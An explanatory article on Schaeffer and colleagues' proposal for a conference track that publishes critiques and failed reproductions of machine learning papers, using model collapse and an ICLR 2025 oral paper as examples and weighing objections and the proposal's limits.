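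Schaeffer and colleagues want the track to accept critiques of papers whose numbers are right but whose interpretation is wrong, as well as failed attempts to reproduce a result. Their example is model collapse, the claim that language models will rapidly get worse as they train on text written by earlier models. The experiments behind it discarded all the original data at each step. When other researchers kept the original data and added the new text to it, the models hardly got worse. The claim had shaped expectations about a whole research direction, so a critique like this can correct views of how promising a direction is, as well as individual results.

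As a sample submission, the team released a critique of a paper that ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2025, which few papers receive. The critics reexamined the paper's evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the central claim.

One objection to the track is that the main conferences already publish important critiques. For example, a 2021 paper that reexamined deep reinforcement learning won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that this paper appeared only after years of work had relied on unreliable comparisons, and that less spectacular critiques are rarely accepted. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope the review criteria would keep out.

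Critics can also be wrong. The team cites the bug that one of the defense's designers found in the first report on *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. This supports giving criticized authors a role.

The track's proposers admit that their case rests largely on anecdotes. They also have a stake in it, since three of their five main examples of contested papers involve critiques that members of the team wrote. Their account may therefore accurately describe how hard it is for critics to publish, but it doesn't show how many sound critiques are never written.

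The proposal is also limited because a submission has to address a particular published work, and a neglected direction may have no paper that needs refuting. In 1998, a researcher who thought the field underrated neural networks could have used such a track only if she had found a flawed paper, such as one that compared them unfairly with support vector machines.
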